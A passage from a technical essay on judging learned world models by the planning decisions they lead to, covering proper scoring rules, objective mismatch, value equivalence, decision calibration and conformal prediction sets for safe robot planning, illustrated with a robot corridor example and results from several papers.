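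They also concede that a miscalibrated model may work well if it ranks the available actions correctly. C, for example, predicts that the corridor will take 4.5 minutes in the morning and 13 in the afternoon. The long way takes 8 minutes, so a planner using C chooses the right route both times, and recalibrating C would not improve its choices. If the long way took 12 minutes, however, the planner would choose it in the afternoon, although the corridor takes 10 on average.

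Some researchers measure only how well a model ranks returns. *MA-WAM* (2026), which plans for teams of simulated agents, uses "calibration" to mean the correlation between predicted and realized returns over eight steps. The rank correlation was positive in all 30 settings, with medians between 0.69 and 0.85 across the three task families. The analysis first standardizes both predicted and realized returns, so it would give the same result if every predicted return were ten times too large.

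## Judging the model by the decisions it leads to

A planner uses forecasts only to choose actions, so an engineer could reasonably ignore the probabilities and judge a world model by the results of those choices. In the corridor problem, those results are measured in minutes. The planner enters the corridor whenever the forecast chance of blockage is below 40%.

| | Morning route | Afternoon route | Average trip | Brier score | Log score |
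|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (40%, 40%) | tie | tie | 8 min | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Model B (20%, 60%) | corridor | long way | 7 min | 0.200 | 0.587 |
| Model C (5%, 90%) | corridor | long way | 7 min | 0.256 | 0.812 |
| Model D (30%, 38%) | corridor | corridor | 8 min | 0.229 | 0.649 |

D beats C on both proper scores, but its trips take a minute longer on average. D's afternoon forecast is 22 points from the true rate of 60% and just below the threshold, so the robot enters the corridor when it should go the long way. C's afternoon forecast is 30 points off but above the threshold, so the robot correctly goes the long way. A's forecasts are exactly at the threshold, and its trips average 8 minutes whether the planner always breaks the tie the same way or tosses a coin.

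### Proper scores as averages over decisions

The threshold comes from the cost of the two possible mistakes. If the corridor is blocked, choosing it takes 6 minutes longer than the long way. If it is clear, choosing the long way wastes 4 minutes. For a general threshold $c$, the planner enters the corridor if $p < c$, and the penalty for a forecast $p$ is, up to a scale factor,

$$\ell_c(p,\text{blocked}) = \begin{cases}1-c & \text{if } p<c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \ell_c(p,\text{clear}) = \begin{cases}c & \text{if } p\ge c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

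With $c = 0.4$ and a scale of 10 minutes, the penalties are the 6 and 4 minutes above.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that a single method of comparing forecasters includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems as special cases. For the two scores used here, the link is easy to derive. Adding up the penalties over all thresholds with equal weight gives

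$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \tfrac12(1-p)^2 \ \text{ if blocked},\qquad \int_0^p c\,dc = \tfrac12 p^2 \ \text{ if clear},$$

which is half the Brier penalty in each case. Weighting each threshold by $1/(c(1-c))$ instead gives

$$\int_p^1 \frac{dc}{c} = -\ln p \ \text{ if blocked},\qquad \int_0^p \frac{dc}{1-c} = -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ if clear},$$

which is the log score. A planner that only ever faces one decision puts all the weight on one threshold. Like the zero-one score, the resulting score is proper but not strictly proper.

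This also explains the reversal between C and D. If the true probability is $q$, a forecast $p$ leads to the wrong choice only when the threshold $c$ lies between $p$ and $q$, and the expected loss is then $|q-c|$. C leads to the wrong choice for thresholds from 5% to 20% in the morning and from 60% to 90% in the afternoon. D does so from 20% to 30% in the morning and from 38% to 60% in the afternoon. The corridor's threshold of 40% happens to fall in D's afternoon range and outside both of C's ranges.

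A longer or shorter alternative route would move the threshold. The table gives the average trip in minutes.

| Long way takes | Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 10% | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 7.5 min | 35% | 7.5 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 8 min | 40% | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 min | 50% | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 12 min | 80% | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

If the long way were equally likely to take any time between 4 and 14 minutes, D, A and C would lose 9, 12 and 17 seconds per trip compared with B, which is the same order as their Brier scores. So the Brier ranking is right for an engineer who doesn't know how long that route takes, but wrong for one who knows it takes 8 minutes.

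The log score gives a threshold of 0.1% about 250 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. This suits a planner that must avoid rare disasters. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a detour, the planner should take the detour when the chance of collision exceeds 0.1%.

Most planners face more than one threshold. A robot arm that replans many times a second makes a new comparison each time, with different stakes, so it makes sense to average over thresholds. But neither standard set of weights is likely to match the thresholds a particular planner faces. An evaluator could record the thresholds that arise during planning and weight the score by how often each occurs.

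### Objective mismatch

Engineers usually train a world model to predict well and then use it to earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called the gap between these two aims "objective mismatch". They tested for it with PETS on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making HalfCheetah run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, then compared each model's log-likelihood (the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better) with the reward its planner earned.

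When the test data were recordings of expert control, models that assigned them a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. This relationship weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear relationship on data representing all of it. Part of the problem is the choice of test states, because a planner that keeps the pole nearly upright gains little from accurate predictions about a pole that has already fallen.

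A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Lambert and colleagues took a trained cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood on validation data fell. The reward dropped to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly, even though the validation data came from the planner's own runs. The planned actions barely changed except at one peak, where a small change in the predictions had a large effect on control. The experiment shows that a good likelihood doesn't guarantee good control. Because the researchers were deliberately searching for a bad model, it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces one.

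Ordinary training did show a milder form of the problem. When Lambert and colleagues tested the controller after each pass through the cart-and-pole data, reward and validation likelihood peaked at very different times. An engineer who stops training at the best likelihood may therefore miss the best controller. They ran this test only on the simpler task.

They proposed giving more weight to training cases near the best trajectory. This helped with small datasets, but performance fell when the training points were too close to that trajectory, because the model then couldn't handle small deviations. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed the remedies others have proposed since in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and concluded that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate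 with the quality of the chosen actions.

### Models trained to predict values

A more radical remedy is to stop predicting the full next state. Planning methods often work with a value function $v$, which estimates the total future reward from each state. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, they repeatedly compute the Bellman update

$$[\mathcal T_\pi v](s) = \mathbb E\bigl[r + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr],$$

the expected reward $r$ of the next step plus the discounted value of the state $s'$ that follows. Grimm and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a model needs to get only these updates right. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if it gives the same update as the real environment for every combination of the two. The larger the sets, the fewer models qualify.

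Suppose a model predicts with certainty that the corridor takes 6 minutes in the morning and 10 in the afternoon. No trip ever takes either time, but both averages are right, so the model is value equivalent when the reward is minus the minutes taken. C predicts averages of 4.5 and 13 minutes, so it isn't value equivalent, although it leads to the right routes. Value equivalence is therefore stricter than leading to the right choice at one threshold, but it doesn't require the right distribution.

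The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. Its model is trained to predict rewards, values and action choices that match targets from real play, and it doesn't have to reconstruct the board or screen. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of losses "uncalibrated" when the model is stochastic. The word has a different meaning here than it does for forecasts. A loss is uncalibrated if minimizing it can produce a wrong model, even with unlimited data and a correct model among the candidates.

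The corridor shows how this happens. Training draws one trip time from the model, takes one from the log and squares the difference. If the model's blockage probability is $p$ and the true one is $q$, the expected loss is

$$100\Bigl[\underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{wrong average}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{model's variance}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{real variance}}\Bigr] = 100\,\bigl[q + p(1-2q)\bigr].$$

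This is smallest at $p = 0$ for mornings, where $q = 0.2$, and at $p = 1$ for afternoons, where $q = 0.6$. Training would therefore move correct forecasts of 20% and 60% to 0% and 100%. The bracketed expression on the right is the expected absolute error, which rewards false certainty in the same way.

The cause is the middle term, which penalizes the model for its own variance. Voelcker and colleagues remove it by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. In the corridor, this leaves 100 times the expected Brier score. They also prove that a deterministic model, which has no variance to penalize, can be enough for correct one-step values even in a random environment. In their experiments, random models could still improve performance, depending on the environment.

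Their correction doesn't fix a second fault, which appears when the same loss also trains the value function. The loss may then pair a simulated clear corridor with a recorded blocked one. Since the two draws are independent, the loss on mornings is smallest when the value function predicts a 6-minute trip for both corridor states, instead of 4 minutes for clear and 14 for blocked. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with a standard method.

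### Decision calibration

An engineer may also want to know whether a plan will cost what the model predicts. In 2021, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues defined a matching form of calibration. Take a set of loss functions $\mathcal L$, and let $\delta$ be any rule that picks the best action for some loss in the set by treating the forecast $Q$ as true. The model is decision calibrated for $\mathcal L$ if, for every such rule and every loss $\ell$ in the set,

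$$\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(Q))\bigr] = \mathbb E\bigl[\ell(Y, \delta(Q))\bigr],$$

where $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the forecast and $Y$ is the real outcome. The left side is the loss the model predicts for the chosen actions, and the right side is the average loss they really incur.

When the loss is measured in minutes, B predicts an average trip of 7 minutes, which is correct. C predicts 6.25 minutes, but its trips average 7. A manager who used C to schedule the next job would start it 45 seconds too early on average, even though the robot took the best route every time. D predicts 7.4 minutes, but its trips average 8.

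A passes, because it predicts 8 minutes and its trips take 8. Decision calibration therefore doesn't ensure a good plan. It makes the predicted loss reliable, and it ensures that the rule designed for each loss in the set does at least as well on that loss as the rules designed for the others, given the same forecasts. These guarantees are enough for deciding whether a job is worth doing, but not for choosing well between routes.

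### Checking uncertainty where it changes a choice

Average scores can hide errors at the few states where uncertainty affects a decision. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested for such errors in distributional reinforcement learning, where an agent predicts a distribution of total future reward for each action. Prasad looked for states where the agent's two best actions appeared to differ in risk, such as a safe action with a modest reward and a gamble that might bring a larger one. Prasad then restarted the game from saved copies of each state and played 2,000 continuations for each action.

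Prasad trained 33 agents with three algorithms on simplified versions of three Atari games. Among the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the continuations refuted between 40% and 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and algorithm. After correcting for the number of tests, Prasad could not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states tested. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and every continuation earned the same reward, yet the agent predicted two wide and different distributions.

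A test that never confirms anything may be faulty, so Prasad also built a small game with real gambles of known size. In this game, the audit confirmed 97% of the states tested, and the predicted trade-offs closely followed the true ones (correlation 0.92). An earlier version of the audit had been faulty because copying the game also copied its random number generator. All the continuations from a copy were therefore identical, and every predicted risk looked false. Anyone who tests a world model by restarting a simulator could make the same mistake.

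The effect on decisions varied by game. Prasad defined the safer action as the one with the better average over its worst 10% of outcomes, and tested the states with the largest predicted trade-offs where the true answer was clear. In Breakout, choosing by one algorithm's distributions gave the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for a rule that ignored risk. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%. Prasad found no signal that a user could check in advance to see which case applied.

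Recalibration didn't help. Only one correction reduced the number of refuted predictions, but it shrank the largest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size, and the corrected agent no longer predicted any real trade-off. Its predictions passed the check but, like model A's, gave no basis for choosing between actions. Prasad tested value predictions, so the error rates may be different for world models, but the method applies to any model that predicts outcomes for each action, provided the evaluator can restart the environment many times from one state.

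*When Should a World Model Move?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predicted next state with persistence, the assumption that nothing changes, to determine when the prediction is worth using. It proves that the probability of a change and the variance of the change aren't always enough to decide. For example, people in two buildings might each move a cart on 80% of days. When the cart in the first building moves, it goes 1 metre left or right with equal probability. The cart in the second always goes about 2.24 metres to the right. The probability of movement and the variance of the daily change in position are the same in both buildings. To minimize average absolute error, the best forecast is no movement in the first building and 2.24 metres to the right in the second.

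Xu and colleagues therefore measure the gain directly. They divide cases into groups in advance and use separate data to compare the loss of the model's prediction with that of persistence. Their rule uses the prediction only in groups where the gain is positive after subtracting a margin for sampling error. On 28,684 monthly time series from a forecasting competition, the loss was 0.599 for persistence and 0.621 when the prediction was always used. The rule used the prediction for 14% of series and reached 0.588. Without the margin, it did slightly better, at 0.586.

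These are still prediction losses. In a grid world where the state depends on the agent's actions, the rule cut the loss from 0.185 under persistence to 0.122. But in a small trial, an agent guided by the predictions succeeded in 2 of 30 episodes with each method. Xu and colleagues adapt the forecast to the evaluator's loss, which is closer to judging decisions, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the agent will act better.

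### Ranking plans from the same state

The planner in *MA-WAM* generates eight candidate plans at each step and follows the one with the highest predicted return. The rank correlation that the paper treats as "calibration" averages 0.81 over short recorded sequences. Because those sequences start from different states, a model can get a high correlation by predicting which states lead to high returns. D does something similar when it correctly predicts that the corridor is slower in the afternoon. To choose well, the planner needs predictions that correctly rank the actions available from its current state.

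In five settings, *MA-WAM* tests this directly by running all eight candidates from the same restored simulator state and comparing their real returns with the predicted ones. The average rank correlation falls to 0.32. The model picks the best candidate 27.5% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. The table shows the same-state correlation alongside returns from separate trials, in which the planner chose among eight candidates either at random or with the model.

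| Setting | Same-state rank correlation | Return, random choice | Return, model's choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.58 | 51.5 | 84.7 | +64% |
| 2Ant | 0.29 | 981 | 1,256 | +28% |
| World | 0.25 | 130.9 | 132.4 | +1% |
| Tag | 0.24 | 109.4 | 110.6 | +1% |
| 4Ant | 0.22 | 1,712 | 1,635 | −5% |

The gains rise with the same-state correlation. On recorded sequences, 4Ant had a correlation of 0.90, the highest among the simulated robots, but choosing with the model lowered its return. Five settings are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in how much room the original policy left for improvement. Still, the table is a reason to test a model on alternatives from the same state whenever the evaluator can restore that state. The model's choices beat random ones in 23 of the 30 settings overall, so even a weak ranking was often useful.

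### When the goal or the policy changes

The main objection to judging a model only by the decisions it leads to is that the result applies to only one task. If the building manager switches to the 10-minute deadline discussed earlier, the value-equivalent model implies that the robot will always meet it in the morning by either route, so the planner has no reason to avoid the corridor. With B's forecasts, the planner sends the robot the long way.

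A change of policy can cause the same trouble even if the goal stays fixed. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues) compares the models that MuZero agents learned in three deterministic games with the real rules. For very short sequences of actions, the predicted rewards were nearly exact. Errors grew with sequence length, even under the policy that collected the data, and were larger for sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In two of the games, models from early in training also badly misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later.

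This matters because planning is supposed to find better policies. He et al. tested the planner with and without its policy prior, a network that steers the search towards actions the agent already favours. They also replaced MuZero's value estimates with random simulated play, to isolate the model's contribution. Without the prior, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse in Cart Pole than planning with the real rules. With the prior, planning gave a limited improvement over the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and none in Breakout. The prior apparently helps in part by keeping the search to actions for which the model is accurate.

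He and colleagues therefore doubt that MuZero's success comes mainly from searching with an accurate model. They suggest the model may instead help the agent represent values and policies well. They studied only MuZero and caution against extending the result to systems that add other training losses. They also did not test whether a model trained to predict full observations would have generalized better from the same data, though they consider this plausible when data are scarce.

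Despite this objection, it makes sense to favour what affects the task if the task will never change. A model of limited size can't predict everything, and one trained on camera images may spend much of its capacity on the pattern of the floor. But the planner's policy changes whenever planning succeeds, so a model needs to be right about more than the decisions it was trained on. A proper score is therefore the safer basis for training a model that will serve several goals or an improving planner. It is still necessary to test the decisions the model leads to before relying on it for a particular job.

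### An experiment that would settle the question

The study by Lambert and colleagues comes closest to testing whether scores predict planning performance, but it compared reward with only one score and kept the goals fixed. A decisive experiment would train several hundred world models on the same data, varying their size, training loss and recalibration, and then run the same planner with each model. It would include pairs of models with equal proper scores but different calibration errors, which the experiments on recalibration lacked.

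For each model, the researchers would compute the Brier and log scores, the calibration error, a score weighted by the thresholds recorded during planning, and the rank correlation among plans from the same state. They would compute each metric on the original log and again on states that the planner reaches. Then they would measure the real return and check which metric best predicts how the models rank by return, first on the original goal and then on new goals not used in training.

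Every model should face the same starting states and the same random events, because comparing them then takes fewer trials. In the corridor, C's trips are a minute shorter than D's. It takes about 112 trips per model for that difference to reach two standard errors if the trials are independent, but about 48 if both models face the same blockages on the same days.

If the log score on the planner's own states predicted returns as well as the task-specific measures did, there would be little reason to train models for particular decisions. If the task-specific measures predicted returns better on the original goal but worse on new ones, the choice would depend on how often the goal is likely to change. If the log score predicted returns when computed on the planner's states but not on the original logged data, much of the apparent objective mismatch would come from scoring models on the wrong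 cases.

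## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A robot that must stay half a metre away from people needs to predict where each person could be a second from now. A model can assign a probability to every position, but the robot's safety then depends on those probabilities being accurate. Engineers who build planners with safety limits therefore often want a simpler output, a prediction set that contains the real outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%, however wrong the model is.

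Conformal prediction produces prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it over several decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it requires no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

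### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version divides the data in two:

1. Train the model on one part and keep the other $n$ cases for calibration.
2. Choose an error score that is larger when the prediction is worse. For a person's position, it can be the distance between the predicted and the real position.
3. Compute the score for each of the $n$ calibration cases and sort the results.
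4. Take the $k$th smallest score as the radius, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the share of misses the engineer will accept.
5. For each new case, let the prediction set contain every outcome whose score would be no greater than the radius.

With 99 calibration cases and 90% coverage, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the set is a disc of that radius around the predicted position. When $k$ is larger than $n$, the set has to contain every possible outcome, so a bounded set with 90% coverage requires at least nine cases.

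The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means reordering the calibration scores and the new score does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

The proof takes only a few lines. If the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, with ties broken at random. If its rank is $k$ or lower, at most $k-1$ calibration scores come before it, so it cannot exceed the $k$th smallest of them. Therefore

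$$P(\text{new score} \le \text{radius}) \ \ge\ \frac{k}{n+1} \ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

For 99 cases, the middle term is exactly 90/100. The argument does not depend on the model's accuracy, but a poor model makes large errors, which lead to a large radius.

This probability is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases, but an engineer usually calibrates once and keeps the radius. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* shows in an appendix that, for independent cases with continuous scores, the coverage of one fixed radius follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and falls below 85% for about 6% of calibration sets. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is just under 1 point.

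### Prediction sets for the corridor

Suppose the robot records 100 new corridor trips with the same frequencies as before, and the score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what happened. For 85% coverage, $k$ is 86. Model C's scores are 0.05 on the 40 clear mornings, 0.10 on the 30 blocked afternoons, 0.90 on the 20 clear afternoons and 0.95 on the 10 blocked mornings. The 86th smallest score is 0.90, so C's prediction set contains every outcome that C gives at least a 10% chance. The set contains only "clear" in the morning and both outcomes in the afternoon.

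Models B, C and D lead to the same sets, so C's overconfidence and D's underconfidence make no difference. Model A's set contains both outcomes at both times because A does not distinguish mornings from afternoons. With B, C or D, a planner that compares worst cases would send the robot through the corridor in the morning and the long way in the afternoon, which is the best plan. D's raw forecast gave a 38% chance of blockage in the afternoon, just below the 40% threshold, so the planner using that forecast entered the corridor, although it is blocked on 60% of afternoons.

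### Sets as constraints on a plan

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses such sets to plan a robot's path among pedestrians. A neural network predicts each person's path from their movements so far, and comparing its predictions with recorded paths gives the calibration errors. The safety limit requires a function $c(x,y)$ of the robot's position $x$ and the person's position $y$ to stay at or above zero. To keep them at least half a metre apart, $c$ is the distance between them in metres minus 0.5.

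The planner knows only the predicted position $\hat y$ and the radius $C$, so it enforces a stricter limit:

$$c(x,\hat y) \ \ge\ L\,C,$$

where the Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that $c$ can change when the person's position changes by one metre. It equals 1 here. If the person is within $C$ of the predicted position, the real value of $c$ is at most $LC$ lower than the predicted one and so is still at least zero. With a radius of 0.8 metres, the robot must stay 1.3 metres from the predicted position, and the coverage of the set becomes a lower bound on the probability that the robot keeps its distance.

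Lindemann and colleagues illustrated the method in a driving simulator, at an intersection full of pedestrians. They say that earlier planners offered valid guarantees only under strong assumptions, such as normally distributed movements. Others have since extended the approach. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses an adaptive version, which adjusts the prediction regions as new errors arrive. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planners for environments with moving obstacles.

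### Covering every step of a plan

A plan is safe only if the prediction set at every step contains the real outcome. With 90% coverage at each step and independent misses, all the sets in a 20-step plan would contain the real outcome only 12% of the time.

Lindemann and colleagues use the union bound, under which the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the miss probabilities at each step. For 90% joint coverage over 20 steps, dividing the allowed 10% miss probability equally gives 0.5% per step, so each step needs 99.5% coverage. This requires at least 199 calibration cases, and with exactly 199 the radius is the largest error among them.

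The sets also become wider. If errors in one dimension follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.6 standard deviations either side of the prediction and a 99.5% interval extends 2.8, which makes it 1.7 times as wide. For a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails, the factor is 2.3. A radius based on the largest error also varies widely between calibration sets. With 199 normally distributed errors, it would fall between about 2.4 and 3.7 standard deviations in 90% of calibration sets.

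*Modeling Latent Disturbances* instead calibrates whole trajectories. Its score for a trajectory is the largest error at any step,

$$S(\tau) = \max_t s_t,$$

and the radius is the usual conformal quantile of these scores. If a new trajectory's largest error is within the radius, then so are all the others, which gives joint coverage without a union bound. For 90% coverage, nine trajectories are enough to get a finite radius. If the 20 errors always have the same size, the interval extends only 1.6 standard deviations, as for a single step. If they are independent, it extends 2.8.

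This method also requires a weaker assumption. Consecutive steps of one run depend on each other, so an engineer cannot treat them as exchangeable, but separate runs may well be. A hundred runs of 1,000 steps therefore count as 100 cases. However, one radius has to cover every step, even if errors grow along the rollout. Dividing each step's error by its typical size, estimated from other data, reduces this problem.

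### Error ellipsoids and an in-domain region

*Pixels to Proofs* applies conformal prediction to a latent world model used to plan from camera images. In its three tasks with safety limits, an encoder compresses each image into 5 or 12 features. The latent state consists of these features and their change since the previous image. A network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.

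The error score is $e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$, where $e$ is the difference between the real and predicted latent states and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix describing the usual shape of the errors. The resulting set is an ellipsoid, longest in the directions where errors tend to be largest. To keep the failure probability of a $T$-step plan within $\delta$, the method uses the union bound and allows each step a failure probability of $\delta/T$.

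The planner uses these ellipsoids to compute a tube, the region that the latent state can reach if every error stays inside its ellipsoid. It also chooses feedback rules that keep the tube narrow by steering the system back towards the planned path. The whole tube must satisfy the safety limit and stay inside an in-domain region, a larger ellipsoid built to contain 90% of latent states like those in the calibration data. This second requirement matters because errors recorded on the calibration data are a poor guide to errors in unfamiliar states.

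A classifier labels each latent state as safe or as violating the safety limit. It is trained on images from a simulator in which the limit is known. A second conformal calibration, using only images of violations, sets the classifier's threshold so that the probability of labeling a new violation as safe is at most a chosen value.

The main theorem gives a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the latent state stays in the tube for the whole plan, if the new error scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores and the controller works for a linear approximation of the network around the planned path. The bound contains no term for the error of that approximation.

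The researchers tested the safety limits in simulation with 35 random starts and goals per task. In Reacher, a two-joint arm had to keep its second joint out of a forbidden range of angles. In Cube, an arm had to carry a cube without raising the gripper above 9 cm. In Rope, two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. Each cell gives the share of trials without a violation, then the share that also reached the goal.

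| Task | Full method | Same limits without tubes | No safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100%, 100% | 100%, 97% | 0%, 0% |
| Cube | 94%, 94% | 31%, 28% | 0%, 0% |
| Rope | 100%, 89% | 69%, 61% | 54%, 54% |

The middle column shows results with the calibrated classifier and the in-domain region but without accounting for prediction errors. The tubes therefore made a large difference in Cube and Rope and almost none in Reacher. They added at most about 0.05 seconds of planning time per step.

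These results are good evidence that the planner works but weaker evidence for the coverage guarantee. The paper reports no coverage rate for the ellipsoids or tubes, and a state can leave its tube without causing a violation. Even 35 trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of 8%. For Rope, the miscoverage level was 0.4. If that applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees containment only 60% of the time. If it applies to each of the plan's 10 steps, the union bound gives no guarantee for the whole plan.

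The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix, they came from the same expert rollouts used to train the models. If the network trained on these transitions, the ellipsoids are probably too small. The data sets are large, with 80,000 to 200,000 transitions per task, half used to estimate the shape of the errors and half to set the radius, but the method counts each transition, rather than each run, as a separate case.

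### A divergence radius and an out-of-distribution threshold

*Modeling Latent Disturbances* presents LUCID, a method for models that predict a probability distribution over the next latent state. LUCID plans for the worst distribution among those close to the predicted one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The calibration score is the divergence between the distribution the encoder infers after receiving the next image and the one the model predicted beforehand.

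A distribution within this radius of the prediction can still include latent states that match no real situation. LUCID therefore adds a threshold on an out-of-distribution score, which is higher for latent states unlike those in the training data. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that it accepts ordinary states with a chosen probability, but does not guarantee that it rejects impossible ones.

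A second network then learns to choose the most harmful transitions within these limits, and a safety policy learns to avoid failure despite them. During operation, the safety policy takes over whenever the task policy's next action looks unsafe under those transitions.

The researchers first tested LUCID on a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed, because they could compute the correct set of unsafe states for it. They calibrated both thresholds at 99% on 1,000 trajectories. LUCID's failure rate was 3.8%, compared with 11.4% for a safety policy trained on the model's average predictions. When random pushes replaced the steering fault, LUCID's failure rate was 2.1% and the other policy's was 21.8%.

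With the random pushes and the calibrated radius, LUCID labelled 6.6% of unsafe states as safe. Halving the radius raised this to 27%. When the radius was doubled, few unsafe states were labelled safe, but the share of safe states labelled unsafe rose from 2.3% to 73%. The calibrated radius was clearly better than either alternative, but this test measures the accuracy of the safety labels, not coverage, which the paper does not report.

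In a second simulation, a robot arm tilted one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied between trials, and the robot could not observe them. The researchers calibrated on 200 trajectories and ran 2,000 trials for each task policy. Trials in the table that neither succeeded nor failed ran out of time.

| Safety method | DreamerV3 policy: success, failure | Diffusion policy: success, failure |
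|---|---|---|
| None | 44%, 54% | 55%, 42% |
| Average predictions | 45%, 54% | 56%, 40% |
| LUCID | 73%, 19% | 63%, 24% |
| LUCID without the out-of-distribution threshold | 0%, 43% | 0%, 11% |

LUCID also worked on a real robot arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The researchers varied the friction by putting different kinds of tape on the spatula. With LUCID as a safety filter, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%. In a separate test, the robot used LUCID to choose among eight sampled action sequences, and its success rate rose from 35% to 70%. That test had only 20 trials per method, so the gain amounts to seven more successes. The calibration set had only 50 trajectories, too few to give a finite threshold for coverage above 50/51, or about 98%.

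### Coverage is an average

Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage over all cases, so coverage can be too low in the cases that matter. With the 85% sets for the corridor, the morning set contains only "clear" and is right on 80% of mornings. The afternoon set contains both outcomes, so it is always right. Average coverage is 90%, which meets the guarantee even though coverage on mornings is below 85%.

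*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* cites proofs that coverage at each individual input is impossible for an arbitrary continuous distribution. An engineer can instead calibrate separately for a few groups chosen in advance. For the 50 mornings, $k$ is 44 and only 40 were clear, so the set now includes "blocked" and covers every morning. But the worst case for the corridor is then 14 minutes, so the planner takes the long way.

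The same example shows that a prediction set doesn't indicate how likely each outcome inside it is. At 90% coverage, all four models produce sets that contain both outcomes at both times. A planner that considers only the worst case never enters the corridor and takes 8 minutes per trip, while a planner that uses B's probabilities averages 7 minutes. The set also doesn't measure how bad an outcome outside it would be.

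A planner can use both sets and predictions. Lindemann and colleagues and *Pixels to Proofs* minimize a cost function along the predicted path and use the sets only to enforce safety limits. This seems right, because the planner should weigh a late delivery by its probability, whereas a collision may justify a limit that the planner must obey however much time it could save by breaking it.

### Sets too wide to act on

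A prediction set that contains every possible outcome has perfect coverage but is useless to a planner. Suppose a person walks down the middle of a corridor 2.4 metres wide. If the prediction set has a radius of 0.8 metres, the robot must stay 1.3 metres from the person's predicted position. Even against the wall, the robot is at most 1.2 metres away, so it cannot pass.

Lindemann and colleagues warn that a plan made entirely in advance may be impossible because the prediction regions grow with the horizon. They call this the robot freezing problem and recommend replanning after every step. A more accurate model also helps because smaller errors produce smaller regions. An evaluation should therefore report coverage together with the size of the regions and the robot's task completion rate.

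In one of LUCID's tests, the researchers replayed 100 successful human demonstrations of the block task under 20 different physical conditions. LUCID reduced the failure rate from 47% to 11%, but the success rate rose only from 33% to 34%. The share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 20% to 55%. This may be partly because the recorded actions no longer suited the situation after the safety policy had intervened.

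### From latent coverage to physical safety

A guarantee about latent states doesn't necessarily apply to the physical world. If the encoder omits the pallet, as in the earlier example, the prediction set can contain the next latent state every time and still give no warning of a blockage.

Distances can also be misleading. Replacing LUCID's divergence with ordinary distance in latent space, calibrated in the same way, made the car with faulty steering treat 79% of safe states as unsafe. With random pushes, the same change made the car miss 25% of unsafe states.

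*Pixels to Proofs* addresses this gap with its calibrated classifier, which connects latent states to labelled physical violations. This is more informative than latent coverage alone, but the classifier has its own error rate, and its guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the simulated ones. LUCID also depends on a learned measure of failure. A more direct check is to measure the physical quantity in the safety limit, such as the distance to a person, and test whether it stays within the range the planner allowed for.

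### When the planner chooses the cases

The most serious objection is that calibration data may not be exchangeable with the data encountered during planning, because the planner may act differently from the policy that collected the calibration data. Lindemann and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming that the robot's movements don't affect the pedestrians. They consider this approximately true for a car that drives cautiously, but it cannot be true for a robot arm pushing the object whose motion is being predicted.

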